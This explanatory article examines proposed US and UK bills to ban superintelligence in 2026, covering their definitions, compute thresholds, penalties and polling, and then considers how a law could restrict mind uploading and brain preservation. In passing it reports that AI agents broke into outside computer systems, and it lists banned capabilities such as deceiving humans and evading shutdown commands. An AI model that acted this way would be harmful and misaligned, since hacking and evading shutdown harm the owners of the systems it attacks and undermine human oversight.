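# Proposed laws against advanced AI and mind uploading, and what they would prevent and cost

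## What advanced AI and mind uploading are, and who wants them restricted

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it. Meanwhile, they sell advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. These systems already write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Mind uploading is a separate and far more speculative project to transfer or copy a person's mind into a computer. The usual technical proposal is brain emulation, which means running a computer model that reproduces how one particular brain works. Nobody has emulated a human brain.

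In September 2026, politicians introduced bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament to ban superintelligence. Supporters of such laws argue that governments must prevent a catastrophe that nobody could undo. Opponents answer that the laws would hold back medicine that could save lives or greatly lengthen them. No bill specifically targets mind uploading, but much of the argument applies to it too.

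Mind uploading raises some of the same concerns about control as advanced AI. An emulated person would be a program, and whoever owned the computer could copy it or run it faster than any living brain. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a US nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter was aimed at AI laboratories, but the question applies nearly as well to fast, copyable emulations. Both technologies are also tied to hopes of longer life. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists uploading, brain freezing and head transplants among the ways some technologists hope to keep a mind going after death, and promoters of superintelligence expect it to cure diseases. Anyone who wants to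 stop either technology therefore has to answer the charge that people will die as a result.

### Ban, pause, licence, shutdown

News reports use "ban" loosely for several different measures. Strictly, a ban is a legal prohibition with no set end. A pause, or moratorium, ends on a set date or once a stated condition is met. A licensing requirement allows an activity only if an authority approves it beforehand. A shutdown power lets a government order the shutdown of an AI system or the computers it runs on, but forbids nothing in advance.

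One bill can combine a ban, a pause and a licensing requirement, as the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, does. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote it. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department writes safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys such a system. A voter could easily want the pause and the licensing requirement without the permanent ban.

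Shutdown powers have mostly been proposed separately from other AI restrictions. ControlAI, a British campaign group, worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar measure in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to turn off their own systems, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!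 “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

### From an open letter to two bills

The letter of March 2023 called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they cited earlier cases where society had held back, such as human cloning. The laboratories kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

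By October 2025 the demand had changed from a fixed period to an open-ended one. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October and noted the unusual mix of signatories, which included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatories.

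The Statement calls for a pause, since it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In practice it might differ little from a permanent ban, because the text doesn't specify who would judge either condition, and nobody can certify the consensus required to lift the prohibition. The two documents also define superintelligence differently. In the Statement it beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release it beats them at "most", a threshold AI will cross well before the Statement's.

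Parliament took up the issue before Congress did. In a short Lords debate in January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). That summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, and the bills followed within weeks. Sanders announced his bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Casar published the bill later that month, with endorsements from some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

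Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill (Mondaq, 2026, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government refused to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this type rarely pass without government backing. Ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security, however (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

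No legislature appears to have considered a bill against mind uploading. The closest is *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, which the Labour MP Chi Onwurah brought to the Commons the day after Sobel's bill. It would ban making a person's "digital twin" without explicit consent. Onwurah's concern is the profiles that technology companies build from purchases, likes and viewing habits to predict what people will do. But her provisional definition covers any electronic representation of an individual that is created to simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance" and has traits such as personality and values. A working brain emulation would seem to meet that definition, in which case the bill would require consent for uploading but not otherwise restrict it.

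American states' laws about brains cover only neural data, meaning readings of activity in the nervous system. By March 2026, ten states had drafted bills on such data and four of those had passed, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. A California bill would stop employers from collecting it except for safety, as CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) explains. These measures govern who may record brain activity or sell the recordings, and do not cover copying a mind.

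### Who opposes restriction

The most powerful opponent of such restrictions is President Donald Trump. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar published their bill, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." According to the fullest quotations, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he had told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He may well have been promising to encourage AI in general, rather than deliberately endorsing machines that outperform everyone.

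ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he signed an order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release, and that he has since announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called the warnings a hoax and said that company leaders signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The administration's main argument is that China will not slow down if the United States does.

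Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all asked for more government oversight than Trump wants, but not for prohibition, and they are still building the systems. AI's promoters, as Common Dreams summarises their case, say that machines far beyond human ability could cure diseases, end scarcity and make discoveries that would otherwise take people centuries, if people ever made them at all. If they are right, a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits, and even a pause would delay them.

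Conservative critics are moved more by distrust of the proposed restrictions than by enthusiasm for the technology. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, treats the Sanders bill as a bid for government control of AI and questions who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the Senate has no authority abroad. It also repeats a claim that the American bill "was drafted in London", but the reporting it quotes says only that ControlAI wrote the British bill and was consulted on the American one. The objection about enforcement is stronger, and the bills' backers partly concede it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says that a national law cannot stop another country from building superintelligence, which is why both bills direct their governments to seek a treaty.

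Transhumanists, who want to use technology to take humanity past its biological limits, have their own reason to oppose restrictions. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (Mindplex, 2025) calls giving birth to superintelligent "mind children" humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", a conviction that no evidence about safety would change. Someone who believes this hopes ordinary humans will continue to matter, but would want superintelligence built even if they didn't. This conviction underlies the article's practical objections to the 2025 Statement. It argues that the 2023 letter achieved nothing, that money and military interest are too strong for a petition to stop, that research would move to China or to criminals, and that only a good superintelligence could defend people against a bad one. The first two objections apply more to petitions than to a law with prison terms, and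 the third depends on whether other countries join in.

Some critics of the AI companies reject the premise that superintelligence could arrive. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is no risk of it, and that the danger is the people who control today's software. On that view, a ban distracts from surveillance and the concentration of power.

### What polls have found

Polls from 2023 and 2025 found that most Americans wanted superintelligence prevented or delayed, at least as the questions were worded. YouGov surveyed 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in early September 2023. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the 2025 Statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists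 agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because a person can want some regulation and still want to win the race.

In the first poll on the Sanders bill, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in early September 2026 about temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68% in favour and 25% against, with 63% of Republicans in favour. The question combined the two measures, so the result does not show how many people would back the ban alone.

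Polls with different wording found weaker support for restrictions the same month. In a Politico poll, 48% preferred pausing development of more advanced models and 31% preferred continuing it, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted slower development, but they also expected medical breakthroughs from AI and thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. It is not obvious how a government could slow development and still outpace China.

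There is less tension over speed and control. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC before the November elections, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow", while about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing extinction, compared with 73% who saw a high risk of it hacking into secure computer systems. Taken together, the polls show support for slowing AI development and attaching conditions to it, but none of them measured support for a permanent ban presented by itself with its costs stated.

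### After the midterms

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, calls for restrictions resumed more forcefully. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, and he asked the industry to change course. Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's Claude model. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. Sanders called on the new majority to pass the pause and the ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that action could not wait until 2027.

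The sponsors of the bill to ban AI superintelligence will probably have to reintroduce it. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions are both still in committee. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress sits in January. Trump could also veto any version that Congress passes.

The British government has moved closer to the campaigners' view of the problem but has not adopted their solution. The Commons chamber held its first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes him on the need for binding rules. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", because systems that build their own successors without human involvement had come much closer. He wants the G20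 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the guardrails he has in mind, which are people able to step in when AI goes wrong, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands, but not a prohibition on superintelligence.

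## How a law would ban superintelligence

A law that imprisons people for building superintelligence needs a test for it that courts can use and developers can apply before they start work. The American bill mostly compares AI with human ability, but it also limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The British bill's test is whether a system could overpower the state. Both bills also restrict abilities that their drafters regard as steps towards superintelligence, and those restrictions would probably affect companies long before the bans did.

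### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, as Landes notes. Under the act, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

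The sponsors' description of the ban narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, described a ban on AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release described AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

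The earlier wording was much broader. "Match" would have covered AI that is as good as people but no better, and "a broad range" could mean twenty fields out of several hundred, so a prosecutor could have argued that companies were already selling superintelligence. That argument is harder to make under the later wording, but still possible, because it is unclear under either wording which humans the AI has to beat. A system can be better than the average adult at most mental tasks and still be worse than a specialist at each of them.

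Two other phrases from the first summary are missing from the press release. The summary covered systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Without that phrase, a company could sell a deliberately weakened model that its customers could restore to full strength. The summary also covered AI able to undermine the US government, while the press release mentions only overthrowing it. "Undermining" is vague enough that it might have included a good propaganda tool.

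The ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Hong Kong news site HK01 adds owning and funding it, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, so investors would be at risk too.

Some systems well short of superintelligence would also be illegal. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar drew attention to a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Deception is the most troublesome item because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Unless the law sets a level of skill, that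 item alone could make ordinary products illegal.

It is less clear what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. Stan describes the ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a ban. According to the sponsors' summary, the new federal agency would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities but the "destruction" of superintelligence. This probably means a developer could repair a system with a precursor characteristic and keep it.

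The pause is simpler and covers what the bill calls advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). According to Stan, it would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition has a deadline, so the length of the pause would depend on politics. An administration that disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and writing lenient rules. If Congress never funded the department, the pause would amount to a ban.

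After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department, a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycle and could order dangerous ones disconnected or disabled. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke with some excitement about "medical breakthroughs".

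People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that these sentences are for certain company decision-makers, and for people unconnected with a company, who violate the law recklessly. Employees who don't make the decisions would be banned from the industry for ten years, according to HK01. The government could also revoke an offending company's right to operate, dissolve it and confiscate its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

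### The British draft

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the British text. The group said lawmakers would soon introduce this draft, so Sobel's bill probably follows it closely. But an MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill with little more than a title and supply the text later, so the wording that Parliament prints could still differ.

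ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system whose abilities would let it seriously harm national security by disabling, sidelining, evading or undermining the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, and it covers systems that have never done any of this or shown any inclination to. Even a perfectly obedient system with these abilities would be illegal, and the government could not build one for its own use. The draft's definition of an AI system is also very broad. It covers systems that adapt their behaviour in ways their developers did not fully specify, which might even include a brain emulation.

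The draft is meant to apply before such a system exists, so most of it deals with what it calls precursors, which it sorts into resources, skills and accelerants.

A precursor resource is a measurable input that contributes to building superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list compute, which here means the capacity of specialised AI hardware, and could add other resources. The Home Secretary could also designate large suppliers, which would have to record who their customers are, how much compute each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of using its compute to commit an offence under the law. The draft sets no limit on how much compute anyone may use.

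A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire things like infrastructure and staff
- developing or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction over the steps that matter. Hacking, for example, would count if the system needed only a target, but not if it needed an expert to guide it.

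The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions to keep developers from improving these skills. Developers would have to filter relevant material out of their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and manage related abilities that could carry over. The last requirement could burden developers the most, because an AI that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking too. The draft would also require the Home Secretary to publish the reasoning behind the precautions, review it at least every six months, and keep the burden on each developer proportionate to the risk.

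An accelerant is a technical goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names automated AI research as an accelerant, meaning research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing, training or testing other AI systems. Research counts as automated only if the AI system shaped its objectives, designs or methods and no person specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer could still use AI to write code for an experiment she had designed. But if she left a group of AI agents to choose and run their own experiments overnight, she could be committing an offence with the same maximum sentence as building superintelligence.

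### Intent, recklessness and good intentions

Under the British draft, a developer can commit the main offence intentionally or recklessly. The intentional version covers work designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, which includes any deliberate, material improvement in a precursor skill. A company that trained a model to be better at breaking into computers, with no thought of superintelligence, could therefore face the same charge as one openly trying to build it.

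The reckless version covers developers who took a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The draft would make this easier to prove by presuming a substantial risk wherever the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. If a developer also ignored a prescribed precaution connected with that risk, the court could treat this as enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

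The clause on defences is the one most directly relevant to medicine. Someone charged with the intentional offence could not escape conviction by showing that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", that it was a by-product of other research, or that the developer had followed a voluntary safety code.

The clause rules out good intentions as a defence because allowing them would mean convicting almost nobody. Every company trying to build superintelligence says that it will benefit humanity, and most of the people involved presumably believe it. Criminal law also tends to treat motive as irrelevant to guilt, so someone who robs a bank to pay for an operation is still guilty of robbery. Superintelligence is a harder case because some people think building it is a plausible way to cure cancer in general, which robbing banks is not. Under the clause, Parliament would decide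 once, for every project, that no medical benefit could justify the risk, and a jury could not revisit the question.

However, the clause applies only to the intentional offence. When a developer is charged with recklessness, the court has to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and it seems natural to consider the purpose of the work, as a lawyer defending a cancer laboratory would certainly argue. Under the draft, a court judging recklessness could give credit for extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence from being built, but not for precautions meant to manage it afterwards, so a company could not defend itself by saying that it had found a way to keep its superintelligence under control.

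People convicted of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could therefore be fined up to £100 million, and a start-up with a turnover of £20 million could be fined up to £18 million, nearly a year's revenue. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about £137,000 a day for the £1 billion company. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and normally order their destruction.

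The British draft is harsher than the American bill on ordinary employees. Anyone partly responsible for another person's offence would count as having committed it. To avoid liability, an employee would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A judge would have to consider seniority in sentencing, so a junior engineer would be unlikely to get a life sentence, although the maximum is the same as for the chief executive. The draft does protect whistleblowers, as well as developers who report an accident after taking the required measures.

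ControlAI's text still needs editing. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions cites section 13(7), which covers how often the Home Secretary reviews the reasoning behind those precautions. It should cite section 13(9), which contains the offence.

### Ability, outcome or training compute

The bills would ban systems based on what they can do compared with people, what they could do to a government or to humanity, or how much computation went into training them. Each criterion would allow some dangerous systems and ban some harmless ones.

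Comparing AI with human ability comes closest to what people mean by superintelligence, but whether a system beats humans at "most" tasks depends on how the tasks are listed. Suppose that a regulator tests a system on 100 tasks and it beats humans on 48, so it is legal. If the regulator then splits one of those 48, such as legal research, into six narrower tasks and the system beats humans on all six, its total becomes 53 out of 105 and it is illegal, although it hasn't changed. Someone would have to choose the list, and companies would fight over every item. A comparison across many fields would also allow a system that is mediocre at nearly everything but brilliant at designing viruses. And it would ban a system that was better than people at most things but that its owners could reliably control, although supporters of a ban would reply that nobody knows how to build one.

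Defining superintelligence by what it could do to a government avoids arguments about whether AI is "really" smarter than people. It also targets the harm that the bills' supporters most fear. But no regulator can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system could overthrow the state. The regulator would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and experts would disagree about how to interpret them. The answer also depends on the state's defences. A hacking system might be able to cripple the police in a country with old computers but be harmless in a country with new ones, so a government could make the system legal by updating its own software. The British wording could cover a fairly narrow cyberweapon if it did enough damage to national security, but it could miss a system that slowly gained influence by being useful, until officials could no longer manage without it.

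Both definitions have the problem that a developer may discover a model is illegal only after building it, because developers often can't tell what a model can do until they have trained and tested it.

Training compute has the great advantage that a developer can calculate it beforehand. For a standard language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values that the model learns) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text that it trains on), and then by 6, which is roughly the number of operations needed for each parameter and token. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 12.5 trillion tokens takes

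6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations,

or three times the American threshold. Training the same model on 4 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and the pause would not apply.

But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A very large model trained only on weather records could exceed the threshold without threatening anyone. A smaller model could be dangerous while staying below it, particularly if its developer trained it on a larger model's answers. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without using more training compute, by giving it tools, letting it reason for longer or running many copies together.

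Fixed thresholds also become less effective over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 next year, just enough to trigger the pause, and about 3.3 × 10^24 the year after, well below the threshold. The law would then allow anyone to build a model it was written to stop. Lowering the threshold every year would solve this, but the law would then cover more and more ordinary software.

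The 10^25 threshold is also fairly strict. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would cover even new models that took no more computation to train than one released over three years ago. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to trigger extra safety duties, and developers can carry on. Another American bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the legislative summary site Congress Docket. It would also let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. That seems a sensible way to keep the definition up to date, but Congress usually can't act faster than the technology changes.

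These faults matter less if the threshold only determines which systems a regulator should examine. A developer whose weather model exceeded the threshold would then lose a few weeks to paperwork, whereas under the American pause they would have to stop work until the new department was ready.

### One cancer model under both bills

Suppose a company plans to train a general model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its main customers will be cancer researchers, who want the model to read papers, suggest drug targets and write analysis code. Because the model will be good at code, it will also be good at finding flaws in software. It won't beat humans in most domains and couldn't overpower a government, so it is not superintelligence under either bill.

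Under the American bill, the company would have to stop as soon as the law took effect, because 3 × 10^25 is above the threshold. Neither of the sponsors' summaries mentions an exemption for medical research. The company would have to wait for the department to open and write its rules, then submit a plan, obtain a charter, train the model and seek approval to release it. The department would probably also ask about the precursor characteristics. The skills needed to find a flaw overlap with those needed to carry out an unauthorised cyberattack, and a model with enough knowledge of biology to suggest cancer drugs might also have enough to help with a biological weapon. The company might have to remove some of that knowledge, which could make the model less useful to its customers.

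Under the British draft, the model's legal status depends on whether it could break into computers independently, and the figure of 3 × 10^25 has no legal significance. Training could begin once a designated supplier of compute had recorded the company's name, the amount of compute and the stated purpose. The model would have the precursor skill if it could find flaws and exploit them to get into a system without help, even if nobody ever used it that way, but not if it could only point out flaws for a human to examine.

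The company's position would then depend on how the model learned to hack. If the engineers had deliberately trained it to break into systems, perhaps to test hospitals' security, they could face the intentional offence, and the cancer research would be no defence. If the skill had emerged unplanned from general training in programming, the charge would be recklessness. The law would presume a substantial risk, and the company's best protection would be to show that it had followed the prescribed precautions and acted as a reasonable developer would.

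Small changes to the example would change how the laws apply. If the company cut its training to 9 × 10^24 operations, it would escape the American pause, but nothing would change in Britain. If it removed the hacking ability, its main problem in Britain would disappear, but the American pause would still apply. If it trained the model entirely outside the United Kingdom, the British development offence would not apply. A hospital in Leeds could then use the model legally, because the draft bans operating superintelligence but not operating a system that only has a precursor skill.

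For cancer research, the American bill is the more serious obstacle in the short run because it would stop every new model above the compute threshold, whatever its purpose. The British draft would not affect most medical work, but it would create a serious legal risk for anyone whose general model got better at hacking, and it has no end date. Neither bill would stop a specialised medical model that stayed below the threshold and had no dangerous skills. The loss to medicine therefore depends on whether the important discoveries need large general models or can come from smaller, specialised ones.

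### Can a law define superintelligence?

Critics of a ban often object that superintelligence cannot be defined in law. None exists to examine, researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and a phrase like "most domains" leaves a great deal for judges to interpret. The objection has legal force in the United States, where courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a company facing dissolution would surely raise it.

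A ban on superintelligence would need a more precise definition than laws against "dangerous" driving or "reckless" conduct. Juries manage to apply those vague words because they have seen plenty of driving and most cases are nowhere near the borderline. But no jury has seen superintelligence, and the companies the law is aimed at will spend years working close to the line, wherever it is.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law doesn't have to depend much on its definition of superintelligence, because it can restrict measurable precursors. Compute can clearly be measured. Hacking ability can be measured fairly well, since a tester can set up a practice network and see whether the model gets in. Manipulation is much harder to measure, because no ethical experiment can test how well an AI persuades people to do themselves serious harm, so testers have to use milder substitutes and guess.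 Weapons design raises the same difficulty, since nobody will build the weapon to check whether the instructions work.

Even where a skill is measurable, the law has to set a limit. ControlAI's draft forbids "material" improvements, meaning those a relevant expert would consider meaningful on the evidence available. The Home Secretary could set test scores as evidence, but they would not be conclusive, so each side in a criminal trial would bring its own expert. This would still be better than arguing about superintelligence, because the experts would be discussing test results from a system that exists. American lawmakers would have to define "deceive humans" in a similar way before it could support a prosecution.

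The reply has a drawback that the bills' supporters tend to mention less often. Precursors are measurable because they already exist. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' computers, so at least some systems already have a good deal of the first skill on the British list. Orlando Advocate's copy of the sponsors' press release lists automating research to build smarter AI among the things AI models can already do. A law against further improvement in hacking, or against automated AI research, would therefore begin to restrict the leading laboratories' current work on the day it came into force.

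The objection about definition is partly right. Lawmakers can probably write an enforceable law, but only by forbidding things more ordinary than superintelligence, which could mean freezing current products. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close will see that as the purpose of the law, but a voter who supports a ban because superintelligence sounds remote might not support such a freeze. Lawmakers should therefore be open about what the law would forbid when they ask for support.

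### The bills' prospects

Before the midterms, the Los Angeles Times reported that the American bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which makes a hearing more likely. It probably doesn't improve the bill's chances of becoming law while Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Some AI safety campaigners are also reluctant to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

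Parts of the bill could pass more easily than the whole. The federal regulator would be the easiest, because it commits Congress to the least. The permanent ban would be the hardest, partly because, as Landes points out, only another act of Congress could lift it, even if researchers later found a way to build superintelligence safely.

In Britain, Sobel's bill is very unlikely to pass in its present form without the government's backing. But ControlAI's draft describes the danger as one to national security, and ministers who want narrower security measures could adopt its register of compute customers, or its required precautions against hacking skills, without a ban or a life sentence.

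## What a law against mind uploading would have to restrict

Nobody can upload a mind yet, so a law against uploading would restrict the work that leads up to it. To upload a mind, a company would have to preserve a brain, image it in enough detail to show individual connections between neurons, and trace those connections to produce a map called a connectome. It would then have to model how the neurons behave and run the model on a computer. Neuroscientists with no interest in uploading already do all of this with flies.

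Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that probably no more than 5,000 work in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. A ban would therefore restrict very few people who are trying to develop uploading. How many others it affected would depend on which step of uploading it prohibited.

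### Preserving the brain

Nectome, an American start-up, is the best-known company trying to sell brain preservation. According to Fortune (2018), it originally planned to put terminally ill customers on life support, anaesthetise them, and pump embalming chemicals through the arteries in their necks while they were still alive, which would kill them. About 25 people, including Sam Altman, paid a refundable deposit of $10,000 to join the waiting list, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*.

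Existing law stops that version. Embalming a living person is homicide almost everywhere, and the customer's consent is no defence. Some countries let doctors end a patient's life by injection, but their laws don't provide for embalming. Those laws could change. *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern* (Stein, 2026) reports on a debate over whether patients who choose euthanasia should be able to die by having their vital organs removed. A country that allowed this would find it harder to explain why a patient could not die by brain preservation, although organ donation, unlike preservation, saves somebody else's life.

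Nectome now plans to begin its brain preservation procedure after legal death. In 2026 its researchers published results from pigs. Future Timeline (2026) reports that when the team started soon enough after death, electron microscopes showed intact cell membranes and clear synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. The team could also trace neurons' branches in three dimensions, but it recovered no brain activity or memory.

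The embalming has to begin within about a quarter of an hour of death, which rules out most deaths. Somebody has to schedule the death and have the equipment waiting, and assisted dying is the only practical legal way to do that. American states that allow assisted dying require patients to take the lethal drugs themselves, and the embalming can't begin until someone has declared them dead. Borys Wróbel of Nectome explained in a New Scientist article that clients would have to donate their brains and bodies for scientific research (reposted in Prisco, 2026, *Huge leap for brain preservation*). In the spring of 2026, IBTimes UK found no confirmation that Nectome had delivered the service to anyone.

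A legislature could ban preserving a human brain with the aim of reconstructing the mind later. Pathologists fix tissue with the same kind of chemicals, so the ban would have to depend on purpose, and Nectome's clients already sign their bodies over to research. A narrower rule would forbid scheduling an assisted death around preservation. That rule alone would probably end Nectome's service, because preservation has to start very soon after death. But it would need an exemption for patients who want to give researchers fresh tissue, for example to study motor neurone disease, and the law would then depend on purpose again.

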